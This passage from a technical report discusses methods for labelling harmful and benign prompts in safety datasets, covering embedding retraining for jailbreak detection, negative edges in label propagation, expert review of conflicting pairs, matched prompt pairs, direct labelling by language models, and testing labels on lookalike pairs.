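A team that finds benign imitations of attacks in its collection can retrain the embedding so that harmful and benign prompts move apart, or add edges that push two prompts' scores apart instead of pulling them together. It can also ask experts about pairs of nearby prompts that a model has labelled differently, or write matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts as extra training material. These repairs mostly help when the two prompts differ in their wording, and help much less when the difference depends on missing context.

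### Retraining the embedding on safety labels

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, retrained a general-purpose embedding model on safety labels and then classified texts by distance alone. For each dataset they trained the model on about 16,000 pairs of texts. Two harmful texts, or two benign ones, made a matching pair, and a harmful text with a benign one made a mismatched pair. Training reduced the quantity

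log(1 + Σ exp[λ(s_n − s_p)])

where s_p is the cosine similarity of a matching pair, s_n is that of a mismatched pair, and λ is a constant. The sum runs over every combination of the two in a small batch. Suppose λ is 20, a matching pair has a similarity of 0.60 and a mismatched pair has one of 0.99. The quantity is then 7.8. If training changes the similarities to 0.90 and 0.20, it drops almost to zero.

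A change of that size would greatly alter the edge weights in a similarity graph. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the edge between two prompts has a weight of 0.92 if their similarity is 0.99, but only about 0.002 if it is 0.20.

Qiu and Li didn't build a graph. They sorted the harmful training texts into 4 to 12 clusters, did the same with the benign ones, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new text's score depends on its distances d_h and d_b to the nearest harmful and benign prototypes:

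exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

This is the harmonic score of an item with only those two prototypes as neighbours, if the edge weights are exp(−d/T). The constant T plays a similar role to the bandwidth. The experiment is therefore fairly close to one step of propagation, and retraining improved its accuracy on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Labels for retraining | Original embedding | Retrained embedding | Trained classifier on retrained embedding |
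|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 7,919 | 79.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 6,000 | 78.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTails | 7,919 | 71.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| TomGibbs | 624 | 71.8% | 89.7% | 95.3% |

The WildJailbreak result is the most encouraging for lookalikes, because every test prompt was written in the style of an attack and nearly half were benign. The original embedding already classified most of the prompts correctly, so it captured some of the difference in content despite the shared style. Retraining removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors.

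However, the method needs many labels. Qiu and Li used a similar number of labels to those in the table again to choose T and the cutoff. TomGibbs, a collection of conversations containing attacks that replace words with a cipher, needed far fewer labels, but it is much narrower. In their smallest case, D'Sa and colleagues retrained their embedding with only about 150 labelled tweets, which helped propagation but left macro F1 below 50.

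A team could avoid this expense by retraining on a public dataset and building the graph from its own prompts, but the new distances may not suit those prompts. When Qiu and Li moved the method from WildJailbreak to BeaverTails, its accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 55.4% for calling everything harmful. Part of the drop comes from a change of task, since WildJailbreak labels prompts and BeaverTails labels whole exchanges. Moving from WildJailbreak to WildGuardMix gave 90.9%, but that figure is probably too high because the two datasets share some prompts.

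Harmful vocabulary also continued to cause false alarms. In TomGibbs, the retrained method flagged 45% of 160 harmless conversations that contained harmful or toxic words, and none of 168 without them. It flagged a conversation if any turn crossed the cutoff, which gave each conversation several chances to cause a false alarm, but that rule applied to both groups, so it can't by itself explain the difference.

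Retraining could make the remaining mistakes harder to find. After retraining on WildGuardMix, the harmful and benign groups were tight and far apart, with a silhouette score of 0.91. A harmful prompt that landed in the benign group would have almost entirely benign neighbours, so propagation would give it a score near 0. In the original embedding, the same prompt might have had a score near 0.5 and gone to an expert.

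Separating kinds of harm can conflict with separating harmful texts from safe ones. Qiu and Li tried further training that also pushed different clusters of harmful texts apart. After five rounds on WildGuardMix, the clusters were much more distinct, but accuracy had fallen from 94.1% to 91.2%. A team that wants labels for fraud, weapons and other harms should therefore check whether training on those categories makes the basic safety label less accurate.

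### Adding edges between opposites

Retraining moves every prompt in the collection. A negative edge affects one pair directly, by recording that two prompts should have opposite labels. Goldberg, Zhu and Wright proposed edges of this kind in 2007. If benign is −1 and harmful is +1, an ordinary edge adds w_ij(f_i − f_j)² to the energy and a negative edge adds

w_ij (f_i + f_j)²

This penalty is zero when the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. Giving an ordinary edge a negative weight would be riskier, because the energy could fall without limit as the two scores moved apart.

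On the harm scale from 0 to 1, the penalty for a negative edge is proportional to w_ij(f_i + f_j − 1)². The averaging rule still applies, except that a neighbour joined by a negative edge contributes 1 − f_j instead of f_j. The locked-out person's request scored 0.75 because of its heavy edge to the harmful request about a neighbour's flat. If that edge becomes negative, the harmful seed contributes 0 instead of 1. The benign question about locks also contributes 0, so the score falls to 0.

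When neither prompt is a seed, the result depends on their other neighbours. Let prompt a be harmful and prompt b benign, with an edge of weight 10 between them and other edges of total weight 1 each. The averages of their other neighbours' scores are v_a and v_b:

| v_a and v_b | Ordinary edge | No edge | Negative edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.519 and 0.481 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
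| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.305 and 0.295 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.590 and 0.390 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.486 and 0.486 |

In the first row, deleting the ordinary edge works as well as replacing it with a negative one. The negative edge is most useful in the second row, where the harmful prompt has slightly more suspicious neighbours but both prompts would otherwise count as benign. In the third row, neither the neighbours nor a negative edge can show which prompt is harmful, but a single expert label would be enough. If an expert labels prompt a as harmful, prompt b's score falls to 0.018 with the negative edge, whereas it would rise to 0.927 with an ordinary one.

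Existing software can solve the new equations if the team gives each item a second node with the score 1 − f_i. An ordinary edge between i and j then joins their first nodes to each other and their second nodes to each other. A negative edge joins each item's first node to the other item's second node. The graph doubles in size, but all its weights are positive and the scores stay between 0 and 1.

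Deciding who should supply the negative edges is harder. An expert who can tell that two prompts deserve opposite labels can usually label both, and two clamped labels carry more information than a negative edge. Negative edges make more sense when they take almost no extra work to obtain, as with the contrasting prompts in XSTest.

A language model could also compare close pairs. Google Research (2023) describes a clustering algorithm that can use embedding similarities without limit but can ask a more expensive model only a limited number of times whether two texts belong together. The number of questions grows almost in proportion to the number of texts, not to the much larger number of possible pairs. The algorithm does not address safety, but a team could divide the work the same way, using the embedding to find close pairs and a language model to compare them.

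Because conflicts are rare, many of those the model reports would still be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 close pairs have opposite labels. A model that detects 90% of these and wrongly reports a conflict in 2% of the others would produce 900 correct negative edges and 1,980 wrong ones. If the locked-out person's request were actually harmful, and its other neighbour were harmful too, a wrong negative edge to the harmful seed would lower the request's score from 1 to 0.25.

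Some wrong edges can be detected. Three prompts can't all have opposite labels, so a triangle of negative edges must contain at least one error. But most wrong edges won't form such triangles, so it would be safer to give the 2,880 reported pairs to experts than to add them all to the graph.

### Asking experts about conflicting neighbours

Google has used a similar idea to train classifiers for advertisements. As *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) summarises the method, it works in rounds:

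1. A language model labels a large pool of examples from a written description of the unwanted content, with few or no labelled examples to guide it.
2. An algorithm clusters the examples under each label separately and looks for places where the clusters overlap. It selects close pairs with different labels.
3. Experts label those examples.
4. The developers retrain the model on the expert labels, measure its agreement with the experts, and repeat until agreement stops improving.

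The process took five or six rounds and about 250 to 450 expert labels, compared with about 100,000 crowdworker labels for the baseline. That is roughly 200 to 400 times fewer labels; the 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to Google's production systems. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts 55–65% better, as measured by Cohen's kappa. This is a relative gain, so the model could still have disagreed with the experts often.

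These results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing conflicts, because the labellers changed as well. Experts might have done nearly as well with a few hundred examples chosen at random. A commenter on Hacker News recalled that random selection had worked better in a comparison they had run. One recollection is weak evidence, but the comparison is worth running before a team relies on the method. Other commenters asked which embedding the clustering used, since the embedding determines which examples count as close.

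Google's method trains a classifier and doesn't propagate labels, but a team could use the same questions to choose seeds for a graph. To find close pairs with conflicting labels, the team would need labels from something other than propagation, which usually puts close pairs on the same side of the cutoff. A language model that labels each prompt separately is more likely to give the two prompts different labels. The team could then take the pairs that the model labels differently and send those with the heaviest edges to experts.

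Labelling both members of a pair can also correct the scores of other prompts. In the earlier template example, 200 benign prompts scored 0.64 because one of them had a heavy edge to a harmful seed. If an expert labels that prompt benign, the seed's harmful label can no longer spread to the other 199, and their scores fall to 0. A benign label elsewhere in the group lowered the scores only to about 0.08.

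The method misses every pair to which the language model gives the same wrong answer. *SafetyPairs* tested this kind of judgement on images, giving eight models a written safety policy and asking whether each image in a matched pair was safe. The models' most common mistake was to call both images safe. GPT-4o identified only 39% of the unsafe images. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may do much better. But adversarial prompts are designed to make models answer "safe", so a harmful prompt that fools the first model will probably never reach an expert this way.

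### Leaving some prompts unlabelled

A team can also abstain, leaving a prompt unlabeled when the evidence is too weak. But abstaining on scores near the middle, as with the sink node, can miss the worst mistakes. At a bandwidth of 0.2, for example, the benign prompt beside a harmful seed scored 0.997, which looks like strong evidence of harm.

A rule based on distance can catch that case if experts have also labelled a nearby benign prompt. The limit on slope can be used to set the distance. If a team trusts only scores that change by at most 2 per unit of distance, two prompts scored 0.9 and 0.1 must be at least 0.4 apart. The team could abstain on any unlabelled prompt within 0.4 of both a harmful seed and a benign one. In regions with few seeds, it could abstain wherever the propagated label differs from a language model's label.

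The remaining prompts can have very accurate labels and still make a poor dataset. In the earlier collection of 10,000 prompts, 9,000 concern topics with no harmful requests, and the other 1,000 include 300 harmful ones. If the team abstains on all 1,000, every remaining label could be correct, but the dataset would contain no harmful prompts.

Abstaining therefore makes sense only if experts review at least some of the prompts left out. In this example, an expert who labelled a random 200 of them would find about 60 harmful prompts, compared with about six in a random 200 from the whole collection.

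Some prompts should stay unlabelled even after review, because another expert opinion can't recover context that nobody recorded.

### Writing matched pairs on purpose

Developers can also create close pairs with opposite labels rather than search for them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI, describes a guard classifier built largely on this idea. Its developers wrote 46 policies, some for harmful content and some for harmless requests, and divided them into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, they required a benign counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. For example, the counterpart to a request for help with arson might be a question about how investigators detect accelerants.

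Language models then wrote the prompts. Each benign counterpart took one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic. The developers applied the same role-play framings, encodings and formatting to harmful and benign prompts, so that these features alone would not reveal the label. Their source pool held 155,769 benign counterparts, and the final dataset had about 1.26 million prompts.

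Experts didn't have to label each prompt, because the generator wrote it to fit a label chosen in advance. The work went instead into writing the policies and checking the output. Automated checks looked for prompts that no longer matched their label, including "benign" prompts that had become usable instructions for harm. A separate check of the real laws, cases and organisations in the benign counterparts found errors in about 3% of the citations.

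The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven test sets. The best of the other open guard classifiers in the comparison averaged 87.0%. This is a good result for a small model, but it doesn't show how much the pairs contributed, because HaloGuard also differed from the other classifiers in its base model, policies and amount of training data. Its developers drew on the training portions of several datasets that they also used for testing. They also used prompts from XSTest, the best-known set of benign lookalikes, as training material, so XSTest isn't one of the seven tests. The larger model's false-positive rate is 3.5% in the summary but 4.7% in the results table.

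An early mistake gives more direct evidence for balancing harmful and benign prompts. The developers at first translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then translated harmful prompts together with their benign counterparts. The same reasoning applies to any feature that appears mainly in one of the two groups, such as a role-play opening.

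*SafetyPairs* comes closer to isolating the value of pairs, though it uses images. The researchers started with unsafe photographs and used an editing model to remove only the unsafe feature. They found this easier than making safe images unsafe, because an unsafe image often has one unsafe feature, while a safe image can be made unsafe in many ways. About 72% of the edits failed an automated check, and people rejected 23% of those that passed, so about one edit in five survived both.

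The researchers then trained simple classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class, with and without the edited safe versions of the unsafe images. Adding the edited images improved performance on other, unedited images. The classifiers used embeddings from four image models, and the benefit wasn't limited to one model. But the edited images also enlarged the training sets, which may explain part of the gain.

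Matched pairs should be used carefully in a similarity graph, because two close seeds with opposite labels move the scores of nearby prompts towards 0.5. It would probably be more useful to retrain the embedding on the pairs first.

Random pairs are a poor substitute for near-duplicates that someone has deliberately selected or written. Three thousand harmful and 3,000 benign prompts can form nine million harmful-benign pairs, so 16,000 random training pairs would cover less than 0.2% of them, and few of those would be near-duplicates.

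### Choosing a repair

The four repairs differ in how many labels they need and in whether they can help with a poor embedding or missing context:

| Repair | Expert labels | Poor embedding | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the embedding | 624 to 7,919 in Qiu and Li's tests, plus a similar number to choose settings | Helps with prompts like the training data | No help unless the input includes the context |
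| Negative edges | At least one nearby seed to show which prompt is harmful | Helps the pairs they join | Can separate two copies of a text if someone knows both contexts |
| Expert review of conflicts | About 250 to 450 in Google's experiment | Corrects the reviewed prompts and some of their neighbours | Can reveal what is missing |
| Matched pairs | None for each prompt in *HaloGuard 1.0*, though people must write and check the policies | Helps through retraining | No help unless the writers include the context |

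The label counts come from different tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison of how many labels each repair needs. Still, reviewing conflicts looks like the best first step for a team with a few hundred expert labels. It also produces data for the other repairs. When experts confirm that two close prompts deserve opposite labels, the team can use them as a matched pair to retrain the embedding. No published experiment appears to have tested conflict review combined with this retraining in harmonic propagation.

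If experts can't label the pairs from the text alone, the team should add context before collecting more labels. Qiu and Li tested this on the TomGibbs conversations by giving their method either the current message alone or everything the user had written so far. The longer input reduced false alarms from 29% to 0% on ordinary harmless conversations, and from 75% to 45% on harmless ones that contained harmful vocabulary. The method also missed fewer harmful conversations, 4.2% instead of 6.3%.

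## From propagated labels to a trained classifier

Google has moderated advertisements with copied labels on a far larger scale than any published experiment on prompts. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe a system that checked 400 million images, collected over 30 days, against a policy on nudity and other sexual content. Running a language model that can interpret images on all of them would have taken too much computing, so the model reviewed fewer than 0.1%, about 400,000. The system works in rounds:

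1. It collects candidates: images close to known violations in an embedding, images from accounts that have broken the rules, and images that an older classifier scored as suspicious.
2. It removes duplicates, inactive ads and images that the model has already reviewed, then picks a varied sample of the rest.
3. The language model answers a question about each image, such as whether it is sexually suggestive. Policy experts wrote the questions and tested them on a small labelled set.
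4. The system copies each answer to other images that are similar enough to count as near-duplicates.
5. All the labelled images join the known ones, and the next search for candidates starts from them.

Copying labels doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The system labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of views of image ads that violated this policy. Qiao and colleagues give no separate error rate for the copied labels.

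This method suits advertising because advertisers often reuse pictures, and a near-copy nearly always deserves the same label as the original. The system requires closer similarity to assign labels in step 4 than to find candidates in step 1. Step 4 accepts only near-duplicates because a wrong link there creates a wrong label, while a wrong link in step 1 only wastes one review.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, show how much it matters to check candidates. They took 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had flagged and found the most similar unflagged post to each. Human annotators judged 34.6% of these neighbours unsafe, compared with 2.7% of randomly chosen posts. The neighbours were therefore about 13 times as likely to be unsafe, but copying the flag to them would have been wrong about two times in three. The search excluded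 posts that Bluesky had already flagged, so the unsafe share among all neighbours would probably be higher.

The Google system's first known violations came from earlier human or model labels, and every label it copies in step 4 comes from the language model, so it does not test how well a few expert labels spread. If the model labels an image incorrectly, the error spreads to all the near-duplicates, and step 2 prevents the reviewed image from going back to the model.

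Copying labels between prompts is also riskier than copying them between pictures. Adeola's altered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals even though a fact had changed, so even a tight threshold could join two prompts with opposite labels. Copying is much safer between prompts that differ only in spacing or punctuation.

### Checking each cluster before labelling it

A team can sample a group of similar texts before giving them all the same label. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, do this to select good training text for language models. They arrange a collection as a tree, with the whole collection at the root, smaller and smaller clusters below it, and single documents at the bottom. Starting at the root, a language model rates a random sample from each cluster between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), and the algorithm applies one of three rules:

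- if the average is at least 1 − β, keep the whole cluster
- if the average is at most α, discard the whole cluster
- otherwise, split the cluster into its branches and sample each of those.

Suppose the algorithm ends with K clusters after rating N documents from each cluster it examined. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average quality of the discarded documents is then at most

α + √(ln(1.3K/δ) / N)

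and the average quality of the kept documents is at least 1 − β minus the same square root. The language model rates at most 2KN documents. With 1,000 clusters, 100 ratings per cluster and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.32, which makes the guarantee very loose. Reducing it to 0.03 would take about 10,000 ratings per cluster.

In practice, the researchers used 100 ratings per cluster and rated fewer than 10% of the texts. One of their collections had 394 million texts, so it could still require tens of millions of ratings. Language models trained on the selected text scored 1–5% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on unfiltered text.

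The savings depend on the tree containing a fairly small number of clusters that are each mostly good or mostly bad. This is the smoothness assumption applied to clusters. Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked it by comparing quality ratings within clusters, which varied less further down the tree. But clusters that are uniform in quality may still mix harmful and harmless texts.

If a team used the algorithm for safety labels, clusters that mix similar-looking harmful and benign texts would require many language model judgments but be fairly safe. The algorithm would keep splitting them, if necessary until the model had judged every text. Rare harm would be a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of a collection is harmful and the algorithm accepts any cluster as benign if at most 10% of its sample is harmful. A sample of 100 from the root cluster would contain about one harmful text, so the algorithm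 would label the entire collection benign and stop. The guarantee would still hold, because it limits the average error, not the number of harmful texts missed. Showing with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of a cluster is harmful takes about 3,000 rated texts, none of them harmful.

### What a classifier learns from wrong labels

A classifier trained on propagated labels can correct some of the errors in them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training prompts have the wrong label. If the errors are scattered at random, about 98% of the labels on any common kind of prompt are still right, and a classifier that learns the general pattern will usually predict the right label for the mislabeled prompts too.

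If all 200 errors are on requests from people locked out of their own homes, the classifier learns that such requests are harmful. It has the full text, so it could in principle distinguish "my flat" from "my neighbour's flat", but both are labelled harmful in the training data. Adding more prompts labelled in the same way would strengthen the mistake. Propagation tends to produce this kind of error because it gives similar prompts similar scores.

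Scattered errors also cause problems when harmful prompts are rare. In a collection with 100 harmful prompts and 9,900 benign ones, reversing 2% of the labels at random leaves about 98 correct "harmful" labels and adds about 198 false ones. A classifier can still recover if the false labels are spread thinly over many topics, but a large model may memorise some of them.

One possible remedy is to train only on confident labels, but this can change the balance between the classes. Ludwig, Alves Pinto and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unraveling the Dynamics of Semi-Supervised Hate Speech Detection* using pseudo-labels, which are labels that one model predicts for training another. They trained a "teacher" model on 100 hateful and 100 normal comments, had it label more comments, and trained a "student" on the original labels and a selection of the new ones. They used no graph, so the errors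 came from the teacher rather than from neighbouring items.

The teacher was more confident and more accurate on normal comments, even though its training data was balanced. Keeping only labels with at least 80% confidence therefore favoured normal comments. As the share of hate speech in the unlabelled data rose from 10% to 50%, this rule selected fewer labels and more of them were wrong, but the classes became more balanced. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the student's performance stayed fairly stable. Above 50%, its performance fell, in some cases below that of a model trained on the 200 comments alone.

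Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the number of pseudo-labels, their accuracy and the share that are hateful have to be judged together. Harm scores need the same caution, because abstaining on uncertain prompts can remove most of the harmful prompts.

### How errors grow with distance from the seeds

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, prove a bound that shows where propagated labels are likely to be least reliable. They sort the unlabelled items into rings, with ring k containing the items whose shortest path to a seed has k edges. Three totals describe each ring:

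- s_k, the weight of edges that join its items to items with a different correct label
- I_k, the weight of edges leading inwards, to the ring closer to the seeds
- O_k, the weight of edges leading outwards, to the next ring.

Let c_k = s_k/I_k and γ_k = O_k/I_k. The average error in ring k is at most a constant times d_1 + … + d_k, where

d_k = c_k + γ_k c_(k+1) + γ_k γ_(k+1) c_(k+2) + …

The sum grows with each ring, so items further from the seeds have a weaker guarantee. Edges between lookalikes with opposite labels increase s_k directly.

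Problems in an outer ring can also affect items closer to the seeds. For example, two rings might have c_1 = 0.05 and c_2 = 0.4. If the inner ring has four times as much weight leading inwards as outwards, γ_1 is 0.25 and d_1 is 0.15. If it has twice as much leading outwards, γ_1 is 2 and d_1 is 0.85. These numbers aren't error rates, because of the unknown constant. The proof also assumes that items with outward edges are labelled about as accurately as the rest of their ring, which may be false if lookalikes are concentrated among them.

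Pukdee and colleagues then trained classifiers on propagated labels, starting from 100 labelled items in each of four datasets. They compared propagation with a method that combines hand-written labelling rules, and with a version of propagation that uses both the graph and the rules. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on new items:

| Source of training labels | YouTube spam | SMS spam | Basketball images | Links between chemicals and diseases |
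|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 82.0% | 94.3% | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| Combined rules | 87.4% | 96.2% | 82.1% | 68.0% |
| Propagation with rules | 90.3% | 96.3% | 83.1% | 68.1% |

Propagation alone labeled only 12% of the YouTube training items, 9% of the SMS messages and 2% of the texts about chemicals, counting the seeds. The published accuracies imply that nearly all of these labels were correct. The main weakness of propagation was therefore that the graphs had too few edges to reach most items, and the rules helped by supplying information about items that no seed could reach. None of these tasks involved lookalikes written to mislead a classifier, and the training classes were equal in size.

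### Labelling every item with a language model

A language model can also label every item directly by reading it alongside the written policy. The model can then use details such as "my neighbour's", which may barely change an embedding. This makes direct labelling the most serious alternative to propagation.

Majumdar and colleagues tested it on the random Bluesky posts and on the unflagged neighbours of flagged posts. Two of the researchers labelled each post, and a third settled disagreements, but none of them was a professional moderator. The best model, Gemini 3.5, received the full policy. Its published precision and recall imply roughly these results:

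| Sample of 1,000 posts | Unsafe posts missed | Safe posts wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 9 of 27 (33%) | 15 of 973 (1.5%) | 97.6% |
| Neighbours of flagged posts | 45 of 346 (13%) | 75 of 654 (11.5%) | 88.0% |

Labelling every post in the random sample safe would have been 97.3% accurate, so the model's 97.6% accuracy there is little evidence of how well it detects harm. On the neighbours, the model did far better than copying the flag, but it wrongly flagged safe posts over seven times as often as in the random sample.

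Adding specific rules and exceptions to the policy roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged. Models flagged too much when they were shown the flagged posts most similar to the one under review, so showing them typical examples of each violation worked better. Llama Guard, a classifier trained on its own list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from.

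Cost is a much weaker objection to direct labelling than it used to be. Labelling the 4,000 posts in the full test set with Gemini 3.5 cost $26 to $49, depending on the length of the instructions. A million posts would cost about $6,500 to $12,000, though many of the test posts included images, which text prompts don't. Labelling Google's 400 million images would cost several million dollars a month, so copying labels can still save a lot of money at that scale. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that every model it tested on video moderation was much cheaper than human reviewers, and that small models were as accurate as larger ones.

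Small specialised models can reduce the cost further. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 9 billion parameters on many contradictory policies, so that it had to follow the policy it was given instead of a general idea of harm. It takes less than 0.2 seconds per item, or at most 56 hours for a million items on one processor. Its F1 was 91% on hate speech and 73% on harassment, compared with 87% and 30% for the older GPT-4o. Chakrabarti and Willner work for the company that makes the model, and most of the tests used the researchers' own data. On an outside test of hate speech, both models scored 84%.

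How closely language models agree with people depends heavily on the task. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), the best cheap models matched 97–99% of a jury's labels on posts about research, including sarcastic ones. Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, found that language models given as few as eight examples identified harmful YouTube videos better than two widely used moderation tools. However, the labels treated as correct in that study were the majority view of experts, crowdworkers and a language model. Experts also disagree with each other about some categories, which limits how closely a model can match them. In the study by Jo and Wojcieszak, experts agreed on hate and harassment only 59% of the time.

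Lookalikes are difficult for direct labelling too. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation models on slurs that members of the targeted group may use about themselves without hostility. The models' agreement with human annotators was low, and for some models it was worse than chance. These models probably react to the word itself, much as an embedding places hostile and non-hostile uses close together. An adversarial prompt may also cause the labelling model to give the wrong label.

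### When to use each, and when to combine them

Direct labelling is the better default for a dataset of thousands or a few million varied prompts. It labels each prompt from its own text, and if the policy changes, the team can rewrite the instructions and rerun the model. In *Text2Graph*, direct labelling with a language model had a higher F1 on all five datasets than a graph method that started from the model's labels on 10% of the texts. It matched or beat the graph method even when the graph started from correct labels.

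The graph method used much less energy, and on some datasets it was only slightly less accurate. It did worst when there were many classes. On news articles with 52 topics, 18 topics never appeared in the random 10% of articles chosen for labeling in any of five runs, so the graph could not assign those topics to any article. Choosing the best-connected articles instead raised the number of missing topics to 29. A rare kind of harm could be left out of a dataset in the same way.

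Propagation makes more sense for very large collections with many near-copies, or when experts can recognise harm they find hard to define in a written policy. It also lets a team use the influence weights to trace a label back to particular seeds. A language model can give a reason for its answer, but that reason may not be what produced it.

The two methods can also be combined within the graph. Pukdee and colleagues use the same kind of extra node as soft clamping, but attach it to unlabelled items, with one node for each additional source of labels, which could include a language model. The request from the person locked out of their own flat scored 0.75 because of its heavy edge to a harmful seed. If a language model labels it benign and the new edge has a weight of 1, the score falls to 0.36. Any weight above about 0.46 is enough to correct the label. But if the model wrongly labels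 a disguised harmful request benign, the same kind of edge lowers that request's score too, so the weight should depend on how accurate the model is on similar prompts.

That accuracy is likely to vary across the graph. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) cites evidence that language models label most accurately near the centres of clusters, where items are typical of their surroundings. The model could sensibly label central items and propagation could copy those labels to near-duplicates, while experts judge prompts near the boundary. Google's method of sending close pairs with conflicting labels to experts is one way to find such prompts.

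Chakrabarti and colleagues find doubtful cases without a graph. A language model rewords the policy, a labelling model applies both versions to the same texts, and people review only the texts whose labels differ. The disagreements also show which parts of the policy are unclear. But if both versions lead to the same wrong label, nobody reviews that text, so experts should still review some randomly chosen texts.

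### Testing the labels before release

A single accuracy figure can hide a complete failure on lookalikes. Suppose a collection of 10,000 prompts includes 200 pairs of near-duplicates with opposite labels. Propagation labels all the other prompts correctly but gives both members of each pair the same label, "benign" for 150 pairs and "harmful" for 50:

| Prompts | Accuracy | Harmful prompts missed | Benign prompts wrongly flagged |
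|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 ordinary prompts | 100% | 0 of 300 | 0 of 9,300 |
| 400 prompts in pairs | 50% | 150 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| All 10,000 | 98% | 150 of 500 | 50 of 9,500 |

The labels are 98% accurate overall but no better than chance on the pairs, and they miss 30% of harmful prompts. If experts checked 500 randomly chosen prompts, they would find about ten errors. Only about 20 of the 500 would come from pairs, and the sample would rarely include both members of the same pair.

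A team should therefore test on two samples and report, separately for each, the share of harmful prompts missed and the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged. The first is a random sample of the whole collection, which estimates how often the labels are wrong in ordinary use. The second consists of close pairs that experts have confirmed deserve opposite labels. For these, the team should also report how often both labels in a pair are right, which in the example is never.

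With 100 pairs, the estimated share of harmful members that the labels miss has a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points. If the labels miss none of the 100, the true share is probably below 3%. The random sample may need to be larger, because 500 prompts from this collection would include only about 25 harmful ones.

If the team uses only pairs that a language model labelled differently, it leaves out the prompts that fooled the model. It can avoid this by taking the nearest neighbours of known harmful items, regardless of how any model labelled them. Majumdar and colleagues also started from flagged posts, but they took only neighbours that Bluesky had not flagged, so a team would need to drop that restriction. Experts should label these prompts without seeing the propagated labels, and the team must not include pairs it used to repair the graph.

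The trained classifier needs the same two tests, on prompts that have no near-copies in its training set. If both the classifier and the propagated labels fail on the pairs, more training on those labels is unlikely to help, so the team needs to correct them first. If the labels are right but the classifier fails, it may need more matched pairs in its training set or a larger model.
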